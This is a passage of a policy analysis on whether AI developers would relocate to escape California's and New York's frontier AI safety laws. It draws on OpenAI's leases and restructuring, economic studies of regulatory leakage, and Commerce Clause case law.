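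This lease is some of the only evidence of how a developer behaved while the stricter bill could still have become law. OpenAI may have expected a veto, and it had been considering the building since April, so it may have been too far along to stop. Still, a company seriously planning to leave if Newsom signed the bill could have waited another week for his decision. The anonymous source also described a pause in expansion, a much weaker response than moving existing staff out of the state.

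### OpenAI's restructuring

A year later, OpenAI's executives reportedly discussed leaving California as a "last-ditch" option if the state blocked the company's restructuring. SFist (2025) relayed this on 9 September 2025 from a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its commercial arm into a more conventional for-profit company. California's attorney general, who supervises charitable assets, was reviewing the plan, as was Delaware's. About $19 billion in funding depended on the restructuring, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*.

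OpenAI denied that it planned to leave California. Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025) quotes the company's statement that it was "proud to be a California-based company". The legislature was also considering SB 53 that month, but these accounts connect the discussions of leaving only to OpenAI's restructuring.

Moving might not have solved OpenAI's problem. California's law on charities also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI would therefore have had to move its assets and business out of the state as well as its head office, or argue in court that the attorney general had lost his authority.

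OpenAI and the state settled on 27 October 2025, four weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed to keep the headquarters of both its nonprofit and its new for-profit company in California, and the attorney general agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring.

OpenAI's commitment on its headquarters leaves it some freedom to move. The commitment is subject to the directors' legal duties to the two organizations, so the directors could one day argue that those duties require a move. The nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to relocating either headquarters. This gives the state time to respond, but the memorandum doesn't give the attorney general an express veto. The commitment also doesn't stop OpenAI from moving staff to another state or training models there.

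OpenAI needed the attorney general's cooperation, so its promise is not evidence that it would have chosen California freely. The leases it signed afterwards are better evidence, because the memorandum described OpenAI's office expansion and hiring in the state only in general terms and did not commit the company to any amount of space.

The memorandum also contains safety terms, under which OpenAI's safety and security committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. SB 53 includes no such power. SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases would have gone further, because the memorandum leaves the decision to a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board. Still, OpenAI accepted a possible limit on releases in a settlement that kept it in California, in return for a restructuring it badly wanted.

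### Billionaires, Tesla and company charters

Some very rich Californians moved to other states in 2026 because of a campaign for a new tax on billionaires, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Billionaire exodus?* (2026). The temporary tax, which was on the November ballot, would pay for health care and education. Google co-founder Larry Page spent $100 million to fight it. Newsom, who had signed SB 53, also opposed it and argued that it would drive away investors.

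A founder who leaves over this tax provides no evidence about frontier AI laws, but the case does show that a threat to leave is more believable when leaving would avoid the burden. A personal tax depends on where someone lives, so a billionaire can avoid it by moving, even if the company and its employees stay. If Wiener is right about the reach of SB 53, a developer that moved to Texas but kept its California customers would still be subject to the law. Newsom could therefore consistently believe that the tax would drive people out and that SB 53 would not.

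Elon Musk's decision to move Tesla's headquarters to Austin is also poor evidence about the effect of AI laws, since he announced it long before SB 1047 existed. A company does not leave California just by changing where it is incorporated. OpenAI, for example, is already incorporated in Delaware and could reincorporate in Nevada while staying in California.

### How the companies' positions changed

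OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 partly on the ground that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. In August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, instead asked Newsom to have the state accept a developer's participation in federal and international safety frameworks as compliance with state law (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). This would have limited what a state law could add, but it implied that OpenAI could accept such a law. Lehane also pointed to the billions of dollars in revenue that AI was adding to California's budget.

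Anthropic had earlier shifted from qualified approval of the amended SB 1047 to outright support for SB 53. SB 53 was a milder bill, so the shift may only partly reflect a change in Anthropic's view of regulation.

By September 2026 the two companies both supported SB 813 and AB 1405, two California bills on AI auditing, according to *Californie*, on the French technology site KultureGeek. Newsom signed them on 9 September. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who sponsored AB 1405, said the state could not let industry "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

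Despite that headline, neither law requires a developer to have an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. They regulate the auditors instead:

- AB 1405 requires anyone who conducts AI audits under California law to register with the state, from January 2029 under the original timetable. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years and may not review their own earlier work. They also may not assign a person who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company within the previous 12 months.
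- SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier, in which the state approves "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems and models.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore gave up little by supporting these laws. They may benefit, since under one of the two laws an audit can reduce a company's legal liability for harm. Illinois will also require yearly audits from 2028, so developers will need competent auditors, and California's standards could help the profession grow. OpenAI's support in 2026 suggests that it no longer treats every new state AI law as a danger to the industry, but it might still oppose SB 1047, which would have made audits compulsory.

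### Forms of exit that offices and funding don't reveal

A developer can keep all its engineers in San Francisco while renting computers in another state, so growing offices don't rule out that training has moved away. But moving the computers would not reduce a developer's duties under SB 53, so a data center in Texas is more likely to have been built there for land or electricity than to avoid the law.

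Withholding a model from Californians would be a more serious sign, because it could reduce those duties. A company could do this while expanding its San Francisco offices, and data on leases and venture funding would not reveal it. Detecting it would require comparing the models each developer offers in California with those it offers elsewhere.

Investment totals are also a poor measure of how many startups founders create elsewhere or never create, because a few companies account for much of the money. In 2025 the Bay Area received 60% of the world's AI venture funding but only 22% of the deals, according to The AI Economy's *Half of All VC Dollars Went to AI in 2025*. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, reports that AI startups have been gradually spreading across the United States even though funding remains concentrated. This gives some support to the view that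 founders are choosing other states.

However, the newsletter's data end in October 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the law can hardly have started the trend. PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) also found that the Bay Area had 22% of all US venture deals in the first nine months of 2025, its second-highest share in a decade. PitchBook's analysts expected smaller markets with little local capital to struggle to keep their best companies, which would draw startups toward California.

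Even newer figures might miss a modest effect. If SB 53 led one in twenty Bay Area founders to start their companies elsewhere, the region's share of deals would fall from 22% to about 21%, a change that could easily come from ordinary year-to-year variation. Such an effect would be surprising, given how little SB 53 requires of startups, but the data can't rule it out.

### Threats that work before a law passes

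Developers have stayed under laws that politicians in California and New York had already weakened by dropping bans on unreasonably risky releases and cutting penalties. They may never have intended to leave, whatever the law required, or some may have stayed only because legislators passed a mild law. The leases and investment figures would look much the same in either case. A developer whose threat succeeds in weakening a bill no longer needs to leave, so the absence of departures doesn't show that every threat was empty.

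Legislators also had other reasons for the changes, including doubts about whether anyone could define an unreasonable risk, so fear of relocation may not explain the milder laws. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to observe a state that enforced a strict law despite the warnings, and no state has yet done so for frontier AI.

California may move closer to imposing stricter duties on AI developers. On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing the audit laws, Newsom issued an executive order that brought forward some of their deadlines by about a year and set up an expert group to recommend stronger rules. According to Mondaq, the order raises the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside frontier AI companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch", similar to the shutdown duty in SB 1047. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers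 from AI risks* reports that Newsom also left open the possibility of a special legislative session on AI at the end of that month. He leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide whether developers face these stricter duties.

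## What regulation by single states did in other industries

No state has yet enforced a strict frontier AI law, so the best evidence on the effects of such a law comes from older industries. Economists have measured how factories, power stations and scientists responded when some counties or states had stricter rules or higher taxes than others. Most of these studies concern pollution, which, like AI risk, often harms people other than those who profit from it. Scholars of pollution law have also debated for decades whether competition between states weakens their rules.

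### Why states might weaken their rules

In a "race to the bottom", states relax their rules to attract companies until the rules are weaker than their own residents want. Swire, a law professor, lists this among the usual reasons for setting environmental standards nationally. Revesz (1997), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, states the argument as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states would both prefer strict rules. If only one relaxes its rules, it takes companies from the other. Each state therefore relaxes its rules, either to gain companies or to avoid losing them. Neither ends up gaining any, and both have weak rules that they didn't want. A federal minimum would leave both better off.

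Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, notes that before Congress intervened in 1970, few states found it in their interest to regulate air polluters strictly. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because residents who cared more about factory jobs than clean air would have chosen lax rules even if no factory could move.

### When competition does no harm

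The economists Oates and Schwab (1988), in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*, showed that local governments can compete for industry and still choose the right rules. In their model, each government sets a tax on capital and a limit on pollution, and it wants to attract capital because capital raises wages. In simplified form, each resident's income is:

income = y + f(k, a) − r × k

Here y is income from other sources, and f(k, a) is output per worker, which rises with the capital invested locally (k) and the pollution allowed (a). Investors can earn a return of r anywhere in the country, so the community has to pay them r × k.

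A tax on capital keeps away some investors whose capital would have added more to local output than the return they require. Residents therefore do best with no such tax. They then allow more pollution only while the extra output is worth more to them than the clean air they give up. Because they receive the whole benefit and suffer the whole harm, they choose the same limit a national planner would choose for them.

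Tax revenue can lead a town to accept pollution it would otherwise be right to refuse. Suppose a factory would add $5 million a year to a town's wages, and residents would pay $8 million a year to avoid its smoke. They would rightly turn the factory down, even if the next town took it. But if the town could also collect $4 million a year in tax, the factory would be worth $9 million to it, and residents would accept the smoke. The country would be worse off, because the factory would have paid its taxes wherever it went.

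California relies on capital gains taxes, so it is in the same position as the town with the tax and has a reason to accept more risk from AI companies than its residents would otherwise choose.

Revesz, a law professor at New York University, used this model in a 1992 article to argue that competition between states should not be expected to make people worse off. He added that even if a harmful race existed, federal environmental rules would only shift it to other areas, since states could still relax other rules or cut taxes. Similarly, a state that could not offer AI companies weaker safety rules might offer them cheaper land for data centers.

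Engel (1997), in *State Environmental Standard-Setting*, disputed the model's assumptions. She concluded that states do race to the bottom and that federal environmental law is justified on efficiency grounds. Where the federal system needs reform, she proposed that groups of neighboring states set standards together. Three other scholars, including Swire, published critiques around the same time, and Revesz replied to all four.

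Much of this dispute is about how closely real states match the model. Oates and Schwab's result holds only if the residents of each jurisdiction are alike as workers, no jurisdiction taxes capital, no jurisdiction is large enough to change what investors earn nationally, and pollution harms only the jurisdiction it comes from.

### When harm crosses state lines

The most important condition is not met, because no state could contain a frontier AI catastrophe. California has about 11% of the US population, so it would suffer about 11% of the harm if a catastrophe harmed people evenly across the country. But it receives a much larger share of the industry's jobs and tax revenue, so it would regulate too little if it considered only its own interests.

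The burdens on other states that worried Fu and Phillips-Robins would instead lead to too much regulation, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. Whichever it is, the argument that competition between states is harmless does little to support leaving frontier AI regulation to the states. In a 2001 review, Oates himself saw an important role for local governments in setting some standards but assigned "national" pollutants to the central government.

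Revesz distinguishes cross-border harm from the race to the bottom, since either can occur without the other. States have no reason to relax their standards to keep an industry that can't move, but its smoke can still drift over the border. He also distinguishes both from an argument about lobbying. If environmental groups have more influence in Washington than in state capitals, federal standards will be stricter whether or not industry can move. Supporters of strict AI rules have so far won laws in three states and none in Congress, so the lobbying argument gives them no reason to prefer a federal rule.

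### When strict rules spread

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described a movement in the other direction, toward stricter rules, which he called the California effect after the state's car emissions standards. A carmaker that wants to sell in California has to build a cleaner car. Selling that car everywhere may then be cheaper than making two versions. The carmaker may also support the strict standard in other states, because its rivals would then have to catch up.

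The California effect depends on a market too large for companies to give up, and on one version of a product being cheaper than two. It is also more plausible for rules on what companies sell in a state than for rules on how they operate there. A steelmaker can escape a rule on smoke from California steelworks by moving, so a race to the bottom is a greater danger with rules on local operations.

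Vogel's account fits SB 53's publication requirements better than it would fit a ban on releasing risky models, because an AI company can block users in one state far more easily than a carmaker can design a second engine. New York and Illinois copied much of California's law, as Vogel would predict, but New York weakened its own bill to do so.

### Factories under stricter air rules

The Clean Air Act gave economists something close to an experiment. After 1970 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits on the concentration of four air pollutants. Factories that emitted a pollutant faced much stricter regulation in counties that exceeded its limit than similar factories did in other counties. A company making a large investment in a county over the limit had to install state-of-the-art pollution controls. From 1977 it also had to offset any new emissions with a cut elsewhere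 in the county.

Greenstone studied 1.75 million factory records from 1967 to 1987. He compared polluting factories with cleaner ones in the same county, so that a local recession would affect both groups. He also compared the same factory's growth under the stricter and looser rules. Wind made the comparison fairer, because it can carry pollution hundreds of miles and push a county over a limit for reasons unrelated to its own factories.

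From 1972 to 1987, polluting industries in the strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs relative to the same industries in other counties, though the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 118,000 to 1.07 million. The loss equals 3.4% of manufacturing jobs, which Greenstone calls modest for the sector as a whole, but some industries lost a far larger share. Paper mills in counties that exceeded all four limits lost almost 29% of their jobs over five years. Factories that stayed open shrank about as much as the full sample, so companies were cutting back at existing sites as well as building new ones elsewhere.

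Greenstone could not tell whether the jobs disappeared or moved to other counties. If 100 jobs move from a regulated county to an unregulated one, the first loses 100 and the second gains 100, so the gap between them grows by 200. The 590,000 could mean that regulated counties lost 590,000 jobs and none reappeared elsewhere. It could also mean that they lost 295,000 and other counties gained all of them, with no net national loss. The estimate is compatible with any leakage rate from 0% to 100%.

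Greenstone doubted that all the jobs had moved to less regulated counties. Counties often changed status, so a company that moved might soon face the same rules again, and a steelworks or paper mill is expensive to abandon. He also pointed out that people who lose their jobs usually find others, so the lasting harm is the wages they lose and the disruption they face between jobs.

*Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy* (Cropper, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changes the timing by using the EPA's official designations of which counties were over the limits in 1972. Greenstone had worked these out from pollution monitors because the EPA told him its records no longer existed. Before 1978 the agency classified whole regions, so a clean county could fall under the strict rules because a neighboring county was polluted. The EPA officially classified 2,069 counties as over the limit for particulates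 (dust and soot) in 1972, but only 433 in 1978, when it began to classify counties separately.

Cropper and colleagues found no clear effect of the 1972 designations on jobs in polluting industries. Over the decade after 1978, however, those 433 counties together averaged about 525,000 fewer such jobs than they would otherwise have had. Air quality also improved more there. The total job loss is close to Greenstone's estimate, but they attribute most of it to the particulate rules, whereas he found the largest effects for carbon monoxide and ozone. Their working paper has not been peer reviewed.

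Congress toughened the rules in 1977, just before the EPA changed its map, and Cropper and colleagues can't separate the effects of the two changes. Still, their results show that a place's formal status under a law may reveal little about the pressure on its businesses, since many factories in "strict" areas in 1972 faced little pressure to change. Similarly, the fact that California has SB 53, a mild law, doesn't necessarily mean that AI developers there face much pressure.

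### Power stations around a carbon market

In 2009 a group of northeastern states began the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a market in which power plants must hold a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. Nearby states such as Pennsylvania and Ohio did not require permits, but their power plants supplied the same grid.

Fell and Maniloff (2018), in *Leakage in regional environmental policy*, used generation and transmission data to test whether production moved. They found that it did, with coal-fired generation falling inside the market and gas-fired generation rising around it. *Beneficial Leakage* (Maniloff and Fell, 2015), an earlier version, gives the size of the increase, using a difference-in-differences design that compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. The use of gas plants rose by 12 percentage points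 of capacity in Pennsylvania and 6 in Ohio. For example, a Pennsylvania plant that would otherwise have run at 40% of its capacity would have run at 52%.

Production moved even though complying with the carbon market was cheap. A grid operator can switch from one plant to another within minutes, so even a small difference in cost can change which one runs. But the leakage was partly beneficial, because a gas plant emits roughly half as much carbon as a coal plant for the same electricity. If gas plants in Pennsylvania replaced 100 units of coal power in Maryland, all 100 units would have leaked, but the emissions from generating them would have fallen by about half.

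California's carbon market seems to have had the opposite result, with dirtier plants replacing cleaner ones. Lo Prete, Tyagi and Hohl (2018) applied the same kind of design to monthly data on western power stations from 2009 to 2016, controlling for fuel costs, demand and weather. They estimated that the policy cut generation from efficient gas plants in California by 14% and raised coal-fired generation in the western United States by about 4%, which corresponds to a leakage rate of about 70%.

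A law can leak even if it covers sales as well as local production. California's carbon market also covers imported electricity, but a supplier with both clean and dirty plants can assign its clean power to California and sell its dirty power to other states, without generating any less dirty power.

### Companies with plants in several states

Leakage between power stations happens through a shared grid. Bartram, Hou and Kim (2022) asked in *Real effects of climate policy* whether industrial companies also move production between their own plants. California's carbon market began in 2013 and covered industrial plants that emitted at least 25,000 tons of greenhouse gases a year. No other state had such a rule for industry.

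In the 2021 version of the paper, Bartram and colleagues followed 2,806 plants belonging to 511 listed companies from 2010 to 2015. Financially constrained companies, which found it expensive to raise outside money, cut emissions at their California plants by 33% relative to plants in other states. Emissions at their plants outside California rose by 29% more than at plants owned by companies with no California operations. Unconstrained companies did not change their emissions in either place.

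Bartram and colleagues attribute the difference to how companies choose where to spend. A company with plenty of money keeps every profitable plant running, and the California plants were still profitable. A company short of money favors the plants with the best returns, and a new cost in California lowers returns at the plants there. The cost was significant for these companies, equal to a 9% increase in their taxes, or 15% for those that shifted the most. They mainly moved work to similar plants with unused capacity, so they didn't have to pay to build new ones.

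Bartram and colleagues also describe a large petroleum company that put placards on its California gas pumps warning that the rule would cost jobs. Over the next three years, the company cut emissions by 8% at one of its largest California refineries and raised them by more than 10% at some large refineries in Louisiana and Texas. It did roughly what it had warned of without having to move its headquarters or close a refinery.

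The study reports that the constrained companies' total emissions rose by as much as 21%, which is hard to explain by relocation alone. If a company emits 20 units in California and 80 elsewhere, a 33% cut removes 6.6 units in California, while a 29% rise adds 23.2 units elsewhere, more than three times as much. Unless the receiving plants were far dirtier, most of the increase can't have come from production that left California. Something else may have helped these companies grow in other states after 2013, although Bartram and colleagues controlled for industry trends and company characteristics. The 33% estimate may also be too high because, as with Greenstone's estimate, the comparison group included the plants that took over the work.

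### Scientists and state taxes

People can move too. In *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (2017), Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson studied "star" scientists, the most prolific inventors in US patent records from 1976 to 2010. Patents list their inventors' addresses, so Moretti and Wilson could see each move between states. For each pair of states, they tested whether the number of scientists moving from one to the other changed when the difference between the two states' taxes changed.

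In the long run, when scientists could keep 1% more of their income after tax in one state than in another, the flow of scientists to the first state rose by about 1.8%. The figure for state corporate taxes was 1.9%. Since employers pay corporate tax, this shows that a burden on employers can affect where researchers live. That gives some support to OpenAI's prediction that SB 1047 would make engineers leave.

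These percentages apply to the number of scientists who move, which is small. Suppose 1,000 star scientists live in California and 10 leave for Texas each year. If Texas let them keep 5% more of their income than before, about 11 a year would leave instead of 10. The difference would be hard to see in a single year, but the losses would add up over a decade or two, especially if each departure made California less attractive to other scientists.

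### What shrank and what reappeared

Opponents of state AI laws need evidence that activity reappears elsewhere to argue that regulation leaves the danger unchanged. They need only show that activity shrinks at home to argue that a state will lose jobs and tax revenue. The studies differ in which of these they show.

| Study | What shrank under the stricter rule | What reappeared elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
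| Greenstone | About 590,000 jobs, relative to other counties | Unknown |
| Cropper and colleagues | About 525,000 jobs, all after 1978 | Unknown |
| Fell and Maniloff | Coal power in the north-eastern carbon market | Gas power in the states around it |
| Lo Prete and colleagues | Gas power in California, by 14% | Coal power in the western US; leakage of about 70% |
| Bartram and colleagues | Constrained companies' California emissions, by 33% | The same companies' emissions in other states, up 29% |
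| Moretti and Wilson | The number of scientists in states whose taxes rose | The same scientists, in states with lower taxes |

Leakage was clearest where companies had little to rebuild. Pennsylvania already had gas plants, and the constrained companies already owned similar factories with spare capacity. The Clean Air Act studies show large job losses but no comparable evidence of where the jobs went.

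### Movable computing

Training a model is more like generating electricity than making steel, because a developer can do it on rented computers in another state. The carbon market studies suggest that if California charged developers even a small amount for each computing operation performed in the state, they would quickly move training elsewhere.

None of the three state laws does this, and a developer can't reduce its duties under SB 53 by moving its computers. But California's experience with imported electricity shows how a company might get around a law tied to sales. Under a strict ban on risky releases, a developer could sell a carefully tested model in California and a less tested one everywhere else. Californians would be safer from misuse by people in their own state, but not from a cyberattack that someone in Nevada could launch with the less tested model.

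Developers would probably find this harder than power companies do, because electricity is the same whichever plant produces it, but customers care which model they get. A developer would also have to maintain and support two models. If the courts allowed it, the state could also close the gap by applying its requirements to every frontier model of any developer that does business there.

### Clustered specialists

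A steelmaker stays where it is because it can't move its furnaces. A frontier developer has much less equipment to leave behind, but it depends on researchers who mostly live near one another and can easily change employers. If it moved to another state, it would risk losing the researchers who wouldn't relocate.

This attachment has limits, since Moretti and Wilson found that star scientists do respond to taxes. But a person can avoid an income tax by moving, as with California's proposed tax on billionaires, so the study is weak evidence about SB 53. It would be more relevant to a safety law so costly that developers cut pay or research in the state.

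### Costs relative to revenue

Greenstone cites a Census Bureau survey in which manufacturers reported spending almost $30 billion a year to comply with environmental rules. Manufacturing sales in his data averaged about $2 trillion a year, so compliance cost roughly 1.5% of sales, and much more for the dirtiest factories. At 1.5%, a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, the smallest subject to all of SB 53's duties, would spend $7.5 million a year. That would pay for a lot of documents and reports, and the same work would cost larger companies a much smaller share of their revenue.

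A ban on risky releases could cost far more. If it delayed a new model by a month, a developer that earned $500 million a year from that model would lose about $42 million, or more than 8% of that revenue. The delay would matter even more if a rival released a better model in the meantime. Opponents of SB 1047 could reasonably compare a burden of that size to the air rules that eliminated more than a quarter of jobs at paper mills, but only if the developer could avoid the burden by leaving the state.

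Bartram and colleagues' results suggest that a developer's access to money matters as well as the size of the regulatory cost. Among AI companies, startups are the most likely to be financially constrained, but SB 53 requires almost nothing of them. The leading developers have raised enormous sums, so for now they resemble the companies that did not shift production. But several of them depend on investors to pay for research and computing that their revenue doesn't yet cover. If investors provided less money, a developer might start to avoid costs it could previously ignore.

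These older studies also cover much longer periods than anyone has had to observe AI laws. Greenstone measured changes over 15 years, and Moretti and Wilson's main estimates are for the long run. Lo Prete and colleagues had four years of data from after California's carbon market began. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. That is long enough to notice a developer closing its San Francisco office, but too short to detect the gradual shifts these economists found.

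## Whether a state law binds a developer in another state

The power companies and manufacturers in those studies could avoid a state's rules by producing elsewhere. In August 2024, Andreessen Horowitz and Wiener disagreed about whether an AI developer could do the same under SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz said the bill required no "nexus", or link, between a developer and California, while Wiener wrote in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that it covered anyone doing business in the state.

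### What SB 1047's wording supported

Wiener cited no clause of the bill for this, either there or in his July letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He quoted the bill's definition of an AI model when he rebutted Y Combinator's claim that the bill might cover Google's search algorithm, so he would presumably also have quoted a clause about doing business in California if the bill had contained one. California's data privacy law, to which he compared the bill, expressly includes doing business in the state in its definition of a covered business, so the legislature knew how to write such a clause.

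Andreessen Horowitz therefore seems to have been right about the wording. The question arises under SB 53 as well as SB 1047, because SB 53 also defines a frontier developer without mentioning a location.

The firm's conclusion that developers could escape the law by moving was less well supported. It relied on a presumption that state laws don't apply to conduct outside the state, and cited a 2020 California case, *McPherson v. EF Intercultural Foundation*. The court looked at where the work took place and held that California labor law did not cover work that a non-resident did in other states, even though she sometimes worked in California. By the same reasoning, a developer that offers a model to a customer in Fresno is acting in California, even if its engineers and computers are in Austin. A court could accept the presumption and still hold the developer to any duty that applies when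 it releases a model to Californians.

The presumption would have been a better defense against the duties SB 1047 imposed before training. An Austin developer would have built its shutdown capability and secured its computers entirely in Texas, perhaps a year before any Californian used the model. So Wiener's account fits the duties on release, and Andreessen Horowitz's fits at least some of the duties on training.

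### New York's clearer clause

The RAISE Act leaves less room for this dispute because it covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that where a developer is headquartered does not by itself determine whether the act applies, and advises developers to document their connections to New York.

If a developer trains a model in Texas and gives New Yorkers access to it, the developer has deployed the model in New York. If staff in its Manhattan office use an unreleased version, the model is arguably "operating in part" in the state, although no court has interpreted those words. But if the developer trains and uses the model only in Texas, New York's act doesn't apply to that model. California's SB 53 has no similar wording to exclude such a model, so a court would have to supply the limit itself.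 New York's clause is probably easier to defend than California's lack of one, even though it sounds broader.

New York is already preparing to enforce the act. Large developers operating there must register by 1 January 2027, and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the state may take action against companies that don't register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how. The state's treatment of a developer with New York customers but no New York office would help show how far it intends to apply the act beyond its borders.

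### Four questions for a court

If California sued a Texas developer under SB 53, the court would first decide whether it had jurisdiction, the power to hear a case against that company. A company can face almost any lawsuit in the states where it is "at home", usually those where it is incorporated and headquartered. Elsewhere, it can be sued only if it chose to do business in the state and the lawsuit relates to that business. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the Supreme Court let Montana courts hear a case about a fatal crash there because Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same model in Montana, even though it had originally sold the car in another state.

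A developer that moved its headquarters out of California could avoid some lawsuits there, but not lawsuits about a model it still sold to Californians.

The court would then ask what the legislature meant the law to cover. Courts presume that a state law does not reach beyond the state, but this is a rule for reading statutes, so legislators can overcome it by making their intention clear. California courts also consider a law's purpose and history, and Wiener's letters would have helped the state on this question had SB 1047 become law.

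The remaining two questions come from the dormant Commerce Clause, which courts infer from Congress's constitutional power to regulate trade between states. A state law that treats outsiders worse than locals is almost always invalid. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a New Jersey law that closed the state's private landfills to other states' garbage but not to local garbage. SB 53 does not discriminate in this way, since it imposes the same duties on a developer in San Francisco as on one in Austin.

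Under the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court upholds a law that treats everyone alike unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, so that they would carry an Arizona label, instead of at its plant 31 miles away in California. The grower would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower because the state's interest in the reputation of its melons was too slight to justify that cost.

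Andreessen Horowitz argued that SB 1047 would fail this test because its burdens were "tremendous" and its benefits to California "essentially nil", partly because federal law already prohibits people from building weapons of mass destruction or carrying out large cyberattacks. But those laws punish the attacker, usually after the attack, while SB 1047 was meant to keep the attacker from getting a model's help. Governments likewise regulate the storage of explosives even though bombing is already a crime.

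### What the Supreme Court decided about pork

The most relevant precedent is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned in-state sales of pork from the offspring of sows kept in pens too small to turn around in. California imports almost all of its pork, so the law mostly changed how farmers in states such as Iowa kept their animals. The producers estimated that complying would raise the cost of farming a pig by about 9%. They also argued that cuts from one pig are sold across the country, so in practice farmers would have to follow California's rule even for pigs sold mostly elsewhere.

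They mainly argued that a state law is always or almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. All nine justices rejected this argument. Many ordinary state laws influence how companies behave elsewhere, and the Court was unwilling to strike them all down.

Critics often object that California is setting frontier AI policy for the whole country. After *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, that objection can still be a reason for Congress to act, but it is not enough to win a lawsuit.

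The producers also lost their *Pike* claim, but the justices disagreed about why.

| Justices | Could courts weigh this law's burdens against its benefits? | Had the producers alleged a substantial burden? | Vote on the *Pike* claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Let it continue |

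Six justices thought courts could weigh a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, and five thought the pork producers had alleged a substantial burden, but only four thought both. Andreessen Horowitz was therefore right that a majority had preserved the *Pike* test, but it left out that the producers lost. A developer with stronger evidence of its costs might do better, but it would still have to persuade judges to compare those costs with the value of avoiding a catastrophe. Three of the justices thought courts could not compare a farmer's costs with the moral value of treating pigs humanely.

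The Court also left open whether a state may regulate transactions that take place entirely elsewhere. In 1982 it had struck down an Illinois law that let a state official block a takeover offer to shareholders across the country, even if none of them lived in Illinois. In the pork case, the Court distinguished the Illinois law, which directly regulated people with no connection to the state. California's pork rule applied only to meat sold in California.

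### A Texas developer with California customers

If a large frontier developer has its charter, offices and computers in Texas but sells access to its model in California, a California court could hear a case about that model because the developer chose to sell it there. SB 53 also treats the developer no worse than its rivals in San Francisco.

The *Pike* test would probably not help the developer either. SB 53 requires documents and reports, which should cost a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue far less, in proportion, than the 9% the pork producers estimated. SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk would have been a heavier burden, but its similarity to the pork rule would have helped California, since both keep a product out of the state unless its maker has met the state's standard.

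The developer's best argument is that SB 53 directly regulates its Texas office. The law requires the developer itself to publish a safety framework, whether or not it sells anything in California, and the framework covers work done in Texas, such as protecting model weights from theft. By contrast, an Iowa farmer who sells no pork in California has no duties under the pork rule.

A court could read SB 53 as covering only developers that do business in California. Judges generally prefer a reading that keeps a law constitutional, and this one matches what Wiener said he intended with SB 1047. The Texas developer would still have to meet the framework requirement, because it has California customers. Some of the whistleblower rules probably wouldn't apply to it, since *McPherson* suggests that California's labor code doesn't protect an engineer who works only in Austin.

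### The same developer with only internal use

Suppose the developer uses the model only in Texas, for its own research. If the company has no customers, staff or computers in California, a California court would probably have no jurisdiction over it. Even if the court had jurisdiction, California would be regulating conduct that took place entirely in Texas, much as Illinois tried to regulate takeover offers in other states. New York could not apply the RAISE Act to the model.

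A more likely case is a developer that sells an older model in California while its staff in Texas use a newer and more capable one. California could argue that SB 53 entitles it to a summary of the new model's risks because both models belong to one business. That argument would be stronger if the developer used the new model to write code for products it sells to Californians. The developer could answer that nobody in California has bought, used or seen the new model. Neither side could be confident of winning, because the pork case supports California if the court focuses on the company, which does business in the state, but supports the developer if the court focuses on the model, which has not been sold or used there.

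If the internal model escaped and damaged a power grid in California, the victims could sue the developer in Texas even if a California court could not hear the case. But the lawsuit would come after the disaster, which a safety law is supposed to prevent. Relocation therefore threatens rules on internal use more than rules on released models.

### xAI's suit against California

By late 2026, Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, had done more than any other developer to test state AI laws in court. It had sued three states, though none of the suits was about a frontier safety law.

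In the first suit, against California, xAI asked a federal court in the Central District of California to block AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*). Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* dates the suit to 29 December 2025. According to KYGO, xAI argued that the law compelled it to speak and would reveal its trade secrets.

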